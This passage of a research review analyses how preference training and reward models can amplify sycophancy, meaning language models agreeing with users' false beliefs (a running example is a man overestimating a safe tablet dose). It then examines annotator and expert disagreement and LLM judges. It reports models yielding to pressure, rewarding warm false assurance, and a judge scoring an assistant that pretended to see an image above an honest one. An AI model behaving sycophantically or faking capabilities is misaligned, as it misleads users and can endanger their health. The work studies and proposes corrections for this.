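The reward model's error is the same in every row, but with $\beta = 1$ it adds 24 points of sycophancy when the base policy is uncertain and less than 2 when it is nearly certain. The difference comes from the factor $p(1-p)$, which is largest when the base policy agrees half the time and close to zero when it almost always or almost never agrees. This links ambiguity to pressure. If the man doesn't name his tablets, the base policy may be less certain whether twelve is too many, and a reward model that favours agreement can then shift it further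 towards agreeing.

Shapira and colleagues write that a confident base policy effectively eliminates the amplification. The last column of the table shows that this depends on the optimisation pressure. With $\beta = 0.2$, a policy that corrected the man 99 times in 100 ends up agreeing with him more than half the time.

#### Averages and extremes

When the drift penalty is strong, the policy moves little and the change is approximately

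$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\beta} \times \text{reward tilt}$$

where the reward tilt is the mean score of agreeing answers minus the mean score of correcting ones. Agreement becomes more common if the tilt is positive and less common if it is negative.

As the penalty weakens, a few very high scores can outweigh the average. Suppose every correction scores 1. Nineteen in twenty agreeing replies score 0, but the twentieth, which warmly assures the man that his body has adapted, scores 5. The agreeing replies average 0.25, so the tilt is −0.75. If the base policy agrees 30% of the time, training with a penalty of $\beta = 2$ lowers this slightly, to 29%. Reducing the penalty to $\beta = 1$ raises it to 57%, and most of the agreeing replies now give the warm assurance. An appendix to the paper gives the opposite case, in which a rare, high-scoring correction reverses a tilt toward agreement.

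Best-of-N works in a similar way, but only the order of the scores matters. Let $U$ be the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer. Choosing the best of $N$ changes the probability of agreement by

$$N \,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(A,\; U^{N-1}\big)$$

With $N = 16$, the weight $U^{15}$ is 0.86 for an answer at the 99th percentile and 0.00003 for one at the median. The outcome therefore depends on whether the top few percent of answers agree with the user.

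### How annotators' choices produce a tilt

To find out where a tilt comes from, Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects him. For each pair they take the log-odds that people prefer the agreeing answer, and they average these over the answers that the base policy writes:

$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

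Here $y_1$ is the agreeing answer and $y_0$ is the correcting one. The researchers call $B$ the mixed-pair bias statistic. If 60% of people prefer the agreeing answer in every mixed pair, $B$ is 0.41.

If the Bradley-Terry model describes people's choices exactly and the developer has unlimited comparisons, each log-odds equals the margin between the two answers, so $B$ equals the reward tilt.

#### Why a majority for agreement is not enough

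Annotators can choose the agreeing answer in most mixed pairs and still produce a negative tilt. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies tell the man that twelve tablets are probably fine, and 60% of annotators prefer each of these to a correction. The tenth tells him that he could safely take twenty, and only 1% of annotators prefer it to a correction. Agreement wins 54% of the mixed comparisons, but

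$$B = 0.9 \times \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} + 0.1 \times \ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} = -0.09$$

Log-odds grow without limit as opinion approaches unanimity, so one overwhelming defeat can outweigh many narrow wins. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen with any majority for agreement short of unanimity.

This negative tilt would barely help the man. The milder agreeing replies each score 0.41 above a correction, and training favours them once the drift penalty is weak enough. If the base policy agrees 30% of the time, a very strong penalty reduces that by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Agreement rises above 30% once $\beta$ falls below about 10, and it reaches 37% at $\beta = 1$. The result about majorities is correct for average scores, but a negative tilt doesn't prove that training is safe.

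#### When no set of scores fits

People's choices often don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, for example when annotators rank the replies about a bad back in conflicting orders. When the choices don't fit, the tilt can differ from $B$. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which $B$ is 0.32 and the tilt is −0.07.

They also bound the gap. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average difference between the true and the predicted probabilities on mixed pairs, and suppose that all these probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1 - \delta$. Then

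$$\text{reward tilt} \;\ge\; B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

If the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the predictions are off by 5 percentage points on average, the bound guarantees a positive tilt only if $B$ exceeds 0.56, which corresponds to about 64% of people preferring the agreeing answer in every pair. The theory therefore makes a firm prediction only when annotators are strongly biased.

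A developer can't remove the bias by balancing the opinions in the prompts. Suppose half of the prompts come from users who overrate a medicine and half from users who underrate it. If annotators favor responses that match the user's belief, $B$ is positive for both groups, and the reward model can learn to reward agreement itself.

#### Annotators who judge their own prompts

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that people are more likely to prefer an answer that matches the user's views. Annotators might favour agreement because it sounds supportive, even when they know the user is wrong. They might also share the user's mistake and pick the answer that agrees because they think it is true.

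If shared mistakes are an important cause, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such "author-coupled" comparisons produce more sycophantic reward models and policies than comparisons judged by someone else, but they don't test this. A developer could test it by having the person who wrote each prompt and a stranger judge the same pairs of answers.

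The conjecture matters for thumbs-up ratings, where the user is also the judge. It matters less for annotators who invent mistaken users, since they know the belief is false. Independent annotators would help less with common misconceptions than with rare ones. If half the population thinks that muscle turns into fat, a randomly chosen independent annotator has an even chance of believing it too.

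### A test on three public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on questions from SycophancyEval, which adds a user's opinion or objection to existing trivia and quiz questions. In some prompts the user suggests an answer, for instance by asking whether muscle can turn into fat and adding, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others the user replies to the assistant's answer, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

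For each prompt, the researchers generated 128 answers, instructing the language model to support the user's position in 64 of them and to put factual accuracy first in the other 64. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored every answer. The researchers repeated the procedure with answers from a second language model so that the results wouldn't depend on one model's writing style.

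The tilt was positive on about 30 to 40% of the prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user asked "Are you sure?" than when they suggested an answer. It was similar across the question sets and across the three reward models, so the larger models were not visibly better within this size range.

These percentages include every prompt with a positive tilt, however small. If agreement had no effect on a reward model's scores, about half of the prompts would show a positive tilt by chance. The three models therefore gave correcting answers the higher average score on most prompts, but gave agreeing answers the higher average score on roughly a third.

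#### From the tilt to the chosen answers

The researchers then divided the prompts by the sign of their tilt and ran best-of-$N$ with a different language model. As the theory predicts, the chosen answers became more sycophantic as $N$ grew on prompts with a positive tilt and less sycophantic on prompts with a negative tilt.

This result is partly expected, because the researchers measured the tilt with the same reward model that chose the answers, and a model that scores agreement higher will select more of it. But they measured the tilt on answers that another language model had been told to write in agreement or disagreement, and it still predicted the direction of change for answers written without that instruction. The tilt can therefore serve as a warning sign before training begins.

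They also compared the language model from the best-of-N test with a version trained with reinforcement learning. The trained version was more sycophantic over the whole set of prompts. Because this comparison covers only one pair of models, it shows that such an increase can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does.

The share of prompts with a positive tilt doesn't determine whether training raises sycophancy overall. Suppose the tilt is +1 on 35% of prompts and −1 on the rest, $\beta = 1$, and for each prompt all agreeing answers score the same, as do all other answers. If the base policy agrees 30% of the time everywhere, training lowers overall sycophancy by about 2 points. If it agrees 30% of the time on the positive-tilt prompts but only 1% of the time on the others, training raises overall sycophancy by about 8 points. The reward model is the same in both cases, but in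 the second its errors fall on the prompts where the base policy's answers are more evenly split between agreeing and not agreeing.

#### What the measurements leave open

The two groups of answers may differ in more than their position on the question. One instruction told the language model not to correct the user, and the other to recheck the facts carefully. The agreeing answers may therefore have been shorter or more encouraging, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for length or tone. Some of the measured tilt could be a preference for a cheerful style rather than for agreement.

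The prompts are also an imperfect sample of false beliefs. One in the appendix asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue. In another template there, the user suggests the correct answer, and the paper doesn't make clear whether those prompts count toward the 30 to 40%. None of the questions involves a user in danger or a dispute among experts, so the results mainly concern pressure on factual questions and don't show whether the tilt is larger when the stakes are high.

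The researchers also measured the reward models' scores without measuring $B$ among the annotators whose choices had trained those models. The tilt could come from annotators who liked agreement, as the theory proposes, or from networks that learned to reward a friendly tone on other prompts and did the same on these. Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is a feature of people's preferences rather than a failure of reward modelling. Their theory assumes this by giving the reward model unlimited data and letting it assign any score to any answer, but their experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

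The theory also assumes that training reaches its exact optimum, but real training stops earlier and a real network can't adjust its answers to each prompt independently. Companies may use larger reward models and better data than the public ones tested.

### Do unsure models give way more often?

The formula predicts that training shifts an uncertain policy further than a confident one if the reward model favours agreement equally in both cases. Nobody has measured this shift prompt by prompt with a known reward model, but several experiments from 2026 compare how readily language models yield when they are confident in an answer and when they aren't.

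Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, asked seven models each multiple-choice question 50 or 100 times to see how much the answers varied. They then suggested a new, wrong option and recorded whether the model switched. On questions about medical diagnosis, the models switched 29% of the time when all their earlier answers had been identical and 40% of the time when they had varied. On economics questions, the rates were 10% and 38%.

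Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found a larger difference for moral judgements. They showed eleven commercial models short stories about an action and asked whether it was wrong. A user then expressed a fairly confident opposing opinion. In the ten models they pooled, this changed the verdict about 40 percentage points more often on stories where a model's own answers had been split than on stories where it had always answered the same way. But the models were consistent on most stories, so these stories still accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models that opinions moved most.

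Other results fit the prediction less well. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, ranked questions by how far a model's correct answer led the wrong one before any user objected. When the user's objection named an alternative, most of the post-trained models gave up correct answers with a large lead nearly as often as those with a small one. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) reports that initial confidence barely predicted which answers would flip, with a median accuracy of 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

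The results may conflict partly because the experiments define uncertainty differently. In the formula, $p$ is the chance that the base policy agrees after reading the user's opinion. A policy could give the eight-tablet limit every time someone asks neutrally and still agree half the time with a man who is sure the limit is twelve. Its confidence about the dose would then overstate its resistance to him. Yao and colleagues' method separately measures how firmly a model holds an answer and how far the user's claim moves it.

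A weak drift penalty could also produce a model that gives up firm and loose answers alike, as the column for $\beta = 0.2$ shows. The formula can therefore fit both sets of results, so it is hard to refute without knowing how much optimization pressure the developers applied. On the evidence so far, uncertainty makes most models easier to sway, but developers can't rely on a model's certainty to prevent it from giving way.

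### How much the preference stage adds

The title *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* implies that preference training usually makes sycophancy worse. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked this on three families of open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. They ran three sycophancy tests on every copy, which gave nine comparisons of a model just before and just after preference training.

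Sycophancy rose in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The mean change across all nine was 0.3 points, because the falls nearly cancelled the rises. Most of the sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

The covariance formula allows for this because it takes the base policy's rate of agreement as given, whatever caused it, and the tilt can be negative. But the finding weakens the case for treating reward models as the main source of sycophancy. It covers only models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, which their developers trained with direct preference optimisation or a similar method, without a separate reward model.

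A small average change could also hide large changes in opposite directions on different prompts. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) traces which questions a model yields on, using 741 saved copies from 30 training histories. The copy saved after direct preference optimisation predicted most of the released model's pattern, while the one saved after supervised fine-tuning predicted only part of it. This suggests that preference training changes which questions a model yields on, although a later copy would probably resemble the released model more closely in any case.

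### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction to the reward. They consider all policies that agree with a false belief no more often than the base policy does, and look for the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced. They prove that there is exactly one. A developer can reach it by subtracting a penalty from the score of every agreeing answer to that prompt:

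$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \beta \ln \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

When agreeing answers score 1, corrections score 0 and $\beta = 1$, the penalty is 1. This cancels the advantage of agreeing answers, so the trained policy agrees 30% of the time, as the base policy did. If the reward model scores corrections far enough above agreeing answers to reduce agreement, the penalty is zero and does not change training.

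The correction is designed only to stop training from adding sycophancy. It leaves whatever was there before, which would be most of the sycophancy in Yang and colleagues' models. It also controls only how often the policy agrees, not what the agreeing answers contain. In the example where the warm reply scores 5, a penalty of 1.12 with $\beta = 1$ brings agreement back to 30%, but the warm reply's share of the agreeing answers rises from 5% to 89%. When the man is told he is right, he is therefore nearly always told so in the most reassuring form.

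Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. This penalty keeps average sycophancy at its original level, although sycophancy can rise on some prompts and fall on others.

Either version requires the developer to know which users are mistaken, because a penalty on all agreement would also punish an assistant for correctly confirming that eight tablets is the limit. The developer also needs a detector that recognises agreement, including agreement conveyed by emphasis or omission. Training then rewards answers that endorse the mistaken belief without setting off the detector.

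Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their minimal penalty. They cite earlier best-of-N experiments in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy. Nobody has yet shown that the minimal penalty preserves more of the assistant's other qualities than a cruder one.

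## Annotator disagreement on ordinary requests, and what reward models make of it

Unlike the trivia questions that Shapira and colleagues used, many ordinary requests have no known answer. Someone who asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift might want a page of advice or two sentences, and annotators who compare two such replies often disagree about which is better.

These splits don't show up in typical training data. *ResponseRank* (2025) simulates such data by randomly drawing one of the four judgements recorded for each pair. Studying disagreement requires datasets in which several people judged the same two replies. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) released the individual judgements behind two such datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose creators had previously published only combined labels. It examined why annotators disagreed, and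 then how reward models scored the disputed pairs.

### How often annotators choose opposite replies

MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of replies, each judged by four annotators. An annotator picks the better reply and marks it as slightly or significantly better, or calls a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five annotators per pair rate each reply separately for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treat a gap of one point as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. Most of the prompts in both datasets come from real users.

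A pair of replies counts as contested if annotators preferred opposite replies and at least one of them had a significant preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs are contested. A pair is strongly contested if one annotator found the first reply significantly better and another found the second significantly better. Strongly contested pairs make up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2, even though HelpSteer2 has a smaller share of contested pairs overall.

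Weighted kappa compares the disagreement between annotators with what would occur if their choices were unrelated. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The weights grow with the square of the distance between ratings, so a pair of annotators who each find the opposite reply significantly better counts sixteen times as much as a pair in which one calls a tie and the other has a slight preference. The reported kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, so the weighted disagreement was only 27% and 39% lower than chance would produce.

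Careless mistakes could produce similar rates of disagreement. If every pair had one clearly better reply and each of four annotators picked the worse one 12% of the time, 40% of pairs would have at least one dissenter. Finding out whether annotators hold different views requires looking at what they disagreed about.

### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues read 100 contested pairs from each dataset and sorted the apparent causes of disagreement into ten categories. To check whether they applied the categories consistently, three of them labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset and reached moderate agreement (an unweighted kappa of just under 0.6). Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, so the percentages below add up to more than 100.

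| Cause | Example from the datasets | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | "Pretend you are a postgresql server": one reply describes the server, the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length | Gold or silver necklace: 356 words or 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Two regional hot pots: a list of differences or a heading for each city | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
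| Complexity | Schrödinger's cat, explained with more or less technical background | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | Physically disciplining a pet: one reply objects, the other lists methods | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | A garbled sum: one reply gives up, the other tries an interpretation | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
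| Two kinds of refusal | A question that assumes an ethnic group is privileged: two ways of rejecting the premise | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | A mathematics question that one reply answers with an unsuitable algorithm | 14% | 24% |

The first category is the closest match to ambiguous conversations. The user who asks for a pretend database server might want a description of one, or might want to type commands and see the output. Such prompts account for about a fifth of the contested pairs, or roughly 8% of all pairs in MultiPref and 5% in HelpSteer2.

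Style causes more disputes than ambiguity does. Annotators tend to favour long replies overall, but they often disagree about how much detail they want. The man with the twelve tablets might read a three-sentence reply but skip a page-long one, while another user might trust only the longer reply.

How often annotators disagree about refusals depends heavily on the prompts. Disagreements about safety or how to refuse are common in MultiPref, which takes some of its prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. The HelpSteer2 sample contained neither kind of disagreement. A developer who measured disagreement only on HelpSteer2 would conclude that annotators hardly ever disagree about safety.

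### Taste, mistakes and missing preferences

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than annotators' errors, and that factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt influence more than 75% of disagreements. They inferred these causes by reading the replies, without asking the annotators. Length is an obvious explanation when one reply is seven times as long as the other, but an annotator might have chosen the short reply because she was tired.

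*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) interprets disagreement in the same datasets as unreliable annotation. It estimates a reliability score for each annotator, where 0.5 is no better than random, and finds averages of 0.646 for MultiPref and 0.617 for HelpSteer2. But an annotator who consistently prefers brief replies could get a low score on such a scale if most of the group prefers long ones, so the scores don't show how much of the disagreement comes from carelessness.

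An annotator may also have no settled preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some annotations reflect stable preferences, some reflect weak preferences that depend on how the question is asked, and others reflect no preference. It adds that researchers lack the tools to tell which kind a given annotation is.

Some older evidence from summarisation suggests that discussion can resolve much disagreement. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) recount that OpenAI researchers comparing summaries agreed on about 65% of the hardest pairs and 80% of the easiest, and that agreement rose to about 95% after they discussed the comparisons. This suggests that much of the disagreement didn't come from firm differences of taste, although colleagues may give way to each other. Discussion may also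 help less with ordinary requests, because a summary can be checked against the original text, while there is no such text to settle how long a reply about necklaces should be.

The datasets probably contain all three kinds of disagreement. MultiPref can't show whether annotators would repeat their choices, because its four judgements of each pair come from four different people.

### How reward models score contested pairs

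A margin that matched the annotators' choices would be small when they split evenly, moderate when they split three to one, and large when they all agreed. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models behave this way. For each dataset, they trained Bradley-Terry models from Llama 3, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. On HelpSteer2, they also trained regression models, which predict an annotator's 1-to-5 rating of a reply. They tested each model on 500 pairs it had not been trained on. They also tested two larger public reward models, Skywork (27 billion parameters) and Nemotron (70 billion), but only on MultiPref, because both had been trained on parts of HelpSteer2.

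When annotators agreed on the better reply, the regression model trained on combined ratings scored the two replies 1.57 points apart on average. The gap was 1.22 points for contested pairs, 1.34 for strongly contested ones, and 0.86 when most annotators called a tie. The model's scores reflected ties to some extent, but they separated replies that divided annotators much as they separated replies with a clear winner.

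To compare all the models on one scale, the researchers measured how well a small margin identifies contested pairs, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Here, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen strongly contested pair has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen agreed pair. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
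|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 65.1% | 0.49 | – | – |
| Nemotron | 63.8% | 0.40 | – | – |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Regression, combined ratings | – | – | 66.9% | 0.49 |
| Regression, all ratings | – | – | 67.5% | 0.48 |
| Mean and variance, older training | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
| Mean and variance, new training | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
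| Probabilities of five ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

Accuracy here is the share of individual annotators' choices that the model predicts correctly. It can't come near 100%, because when annotators disagree about a pair, any prediction is wrong for some of them.

The first six models give each reply a single score, and none of them detects disagreement better than chance. Most of their AUROCs are indistinguishable from 0.5. If the MultiPref test set has the same mix as the whole dataset, it contains only about 55 strongly contested pairs, and chance would typically move the AUROC by about 0.04. Nemotron's 0.40 is low enough to suggest a real effect in the wrong direction, with larger margins on contested pairs than on agreed ones. Pairs that annotators agreed were ties may explain part of this. If Zhang and colleagues counted those ties as agreed pairs, a model that correctly gave them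 small margins would have had a lower AUROC as a result.

If the reward model scores the 356-word necklace reply above the alternative by as much as it scores a correct answer above a wrong one, training pushes the policy toward long replies as strongly as toward correct ones. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a policy, so they didn't measure this effect.

#### What majority labels explain

Majority labels make a three-to-one split look unanimous, which seems an obvious reason for the overconfident margins.

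Zhang and colleagues checked this by training the same models on every annotator's label instead. The margins shrank, with the average probability that the Bradley-Terry model gave to its favoured reply falling from 79% to 67% on agreed MultiPref pairs and from 75% to 72% on HelpSteer2. But the AUROC hardly changed, because the margins on contested pairs stayed close to those on agreed ones.

Majority voting therefore explains part of the size of the margins, but not why the models fail to distinguish pairs that annotators agree on from pairs that divide them. Training on all labels instead of the majority vote moves much of the error to the agreed pairs, because a prediction of 67% is reasonable when annotators split three to one but too cautious when they all choose the same reply.

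A possible reason is that contested pairs often contain very different replies, such as a long one and a short one, or a refusal and an attempt. A network that has learned that people usually like detail will give a big margin when the replies differ greatly in length, even though people disagree about how long a reply should be. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They also don't break down the margins by cause, so their results don't show whether underspecified prompts get worse margins than disputes about length.

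### Training on agreed pairs only

A developer could instead leave contested pairs out of the training data. The original release of HelpSteer2 excluded the pairs with the most disagreement. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on developing AI characters for social chat, reports that the developers keep only the image generation examples on which several reviewers agree.

Gooding and Mansoor (2023) tested how annotator agreement in the training data affects reward models, using summaries of Reddit posts. They took OpenAI's 64,832 human comparisons, kept the pairs that more than one person had judged, and built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each. One set had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one matched the spread of agreement in the original data, and one was a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested all four models on 1,267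 other comparisons.

The model trained on the full range of agreement levels learned fastest and reached the highest accuracy. The model trained on low-agreement pairs was clearly the worst. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that pairs with an obvious winner mainly teach a model superficial features, and that it also needs some difficult pairs.

They then compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries, using Kendall correlations, which are 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The model trained on the spread did better than the high-agreement model on coherence (0.54 against 0.35) and on selecting relevant content (0.74 against 0.51). The high-agreement model did better on whether the summary was factually consistent with the article (0.75 against 0.35). Adding contested pairs can therefore improve a reward model on average while making it worse at judging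 factual consistency, at least on this task.

Finally, they used each reward model to train a small summariser and measured how much its wording overlapped with reference summaries. Training with the full-spread reward model gave the highest overlap before performance began to fall, and the low-agreement one gave the lowest. With the high-agreement reward model, two of the three overlap measures didn't improve. But word overlap is a crude measure of quality, and the random training set was so similar to the full-spread set that the experiment can't distinguish the effect of careful selection from chance.

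The low-agreement pairs may also differ from those that Zhang and colleagues studied. Gooding and Mansoor give the example of two similar summaries of a question about a road trip, which split 22 annotators evenly. They attribute much of the disagreement to small differences in quality. Such near-ties contain little information about which reply is better.

### Models that predict a range of opinion

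The last three rows of the table come from models that predict how opinions about a reply vary. Zhang and colleagues' new mean-and-variance model gives each reply an average score and a spread. During training, a score difference of less than half a point between two replies counts as a tie, one of up to 1.5 points as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. The model learns to match the whole set of annotators' labels, including ties. It flags a pair as contested when the averages are close and the spreads are wide.

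This raised the AUROC to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2 with no loss of accuracy relative to the Bradley-Terry models. Another model predicts how likely each of the five ratings is and flags a reply that is likely to get both 1s and 5s. It reached an AUROC of 0.65 but lost more than two points of accuracy. The older mean-and-variance method, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed and Zhang and colleagues retrained, detected some disputes but was little better than chance at predicting which reply annotators preferred.

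The results suggest that disagreement depends at least partly on the replies, since no model could predict random noise from the text. They don't prove that all of it comes from differences in taste, because annotators may also make more mistakes on difficult pairs, which a model could learn to recognise.

A signal that scores 0.65 is still a weak warning in practice. If 15% of pairs are strongly contested and the rest agreed, and the signal follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, a developer could flag the 15% of pairs with the strongest signal and a little over a quarter of those flags would be correct. That is better than picking at random, but most flags would be false alarms.

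Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, identify a further difficulty. In a model that gives reply $y_i$ the average score $r_i$ and the standard deviation $s_i$, the probability that people prefer the first reply is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \Phi\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling every average and every standard deviation leaves all these probabilities unchanged, so a record of who preferred which reply can't determine how wide the spread is in absolute terms. Zhang and colleagues' new model gets around this by using the strength of preference, since fixed cut-offs for "slight" and "significant" set the scale.

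Fang and colleagues add two coarse labels to each reply, recording whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of people place a reply above the lower threshold and 16% place it above the upper, its average quality is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the average is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2. They prove that two thresholds are enough to recover both the average and the standard deviation. They also report better reward models and better trained policies on MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and two other datasets with split votes. However, they took the extra labels from existing reward models and language-model judges, which may be poor at recognising divided opinion.

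Other recent work supports the finding that disagreement is partly predictable. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) tests a model that can predict when opinions of a reply will form several clusters. The model predicts this more often on HelpSteer2 examples where the human ratings are more polarised. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) compares small models trained on many human annotations with much larger language models without such training. The small models predicted disagreement better on the HelpSteer2 examples with the most varied ratings, but the large ones did better on a random sample. These papers mostly develop new methods and give little indication of whether the newest single-score reward models still fail the test that Skywork and Nemotron failed.

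### Language models as judges

Zhang and colleagues also had a language model judge the pairs from both datasets, with the option of calling a tie. On MultiPref, it chose a winner in 74% of contested pairs and 73% of agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, it chose a winner less often in contested pairs (57%) than in agreed ones (65%), but the rate for strongly contested pairs was also 65%.

When annotators were divided between a reply that complied with a risky request and one that refused, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. When both replies refused, those that suggested professional help won 77% of the time and those that offered another solution won 74%, while flat statements of inability won 22%. Zhang and colleagues call this bias, but they don't report how the annotators' votes divided on the same pairs. If most annotators also favoured compliance, the judge may simply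 have matched the majority.

The judge scored clarifying questions lower than direct answers. On a set of deliberately underspecified prompts, replies that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, and replies that asked what the user meant averaged 6.94. Covering every interpretation works well when there are two or three, but a reply can't do that when someone asks "How many of these can I take?" without naming the medicine, which could be any of hundreds.

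The researchers also looked at WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges assistants' responses to real users' requests. They used their five-rating model to find the 50 most divisive prompts and read them. For 21 prompts, some assistants complied and others refused, and the judge preferred compliance every time. Eight prompts were underspecified. For six of these, an assistant asked for clarification, and its response lost in five of the six cases.

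These samples are tiny. A judge that preferred compliance only 85% of the time would still have a 3% chance of preferring it in all 21 cases. A judge with no preference would have an 11% chance of marking down at least five of six clarifying questions. The prompts also aren't a random sample, since the researchers chose them for being divisive.

One of these prompts shows what a grader can miss. A user linked to a picture of an integral and asked for solutions using three methods. One assistant said it couldn't view images, asked him to type out the integral, and scored 3 out of 10. Another thanked him for the image, started solving an integral, and scored 8.

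## Expert disagreement where a bad answer can do serious harm

Better-qualified annotators would probably catch some such mistakes. A pharmacist knows the maximum dose, so a warm reply that approves twelve tablets is unlikely to fool her. But high-stakes answers also involve choices that can't be settled by looking up a fact, such as how firmly to steer a suicidal user toward a crisis line.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

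In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate answers to invented messages about mental health. The messages covered ten risks, from supporting suicidal thoughts to punishing someone for behaviour linked to attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). For each risk, the researchers varied how severe the symptoms were and how directly the user described them. For example, one user hints that his "after-work routine" has become more elaborate, and in a more direct version he says he is drinking far more than before. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages.

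Each psychiatrist rated all 360 answers from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors, without knowing which model had written them. Beforehand, the three spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales, rating practice answers and discussing where they differed.

The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers:

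$$\text{ICC} = \frac{V_{\text{answers}}}{V_{\text{answers}} + V_{\text{raters}} + V_{\text{residual}}}$$

Here $V_{\text{raters}}$ is the variation due to some psychiatrists being stricter overall than others. $V_{\text{residual}}$ covers everything else, such as one psychiatrist liking an answer that the others disliked. Perfect agreement gives an ICC of 1, and researchers conventionally call anything below 0.4 poor.

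| Factor | ICC | Mean, psychiatrist A | Mean, psychiatrist B | Mean, psychiatrist C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
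| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

All eight factors are well below 0.4. The lowest is boundaries, which concerns how clearly an answer states the limits of an AI's role and when to seek professional help.

In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described three different outlooks. Psychiatrist A put safety first and generally passed an answer if it couldn't hurt someone. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the user would seek help, so B failed even a harmless answer if it was cold enough to make someone close the chat. Psychiatrist C emphasised cultural context, because an answer that suits one community may be wrong for another. Since an AI can't know who is reading, C wanted it to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional.

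Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement comes from incompatible clinical philosophies and that further calibration would not remove it. The interviews make this plausible, but only one person held each outlook, and she explained her ratings after giving them. Nobody rated the same answer twice, so we can't tell from the study whether these views were stable.

### Strictness and opposite choices

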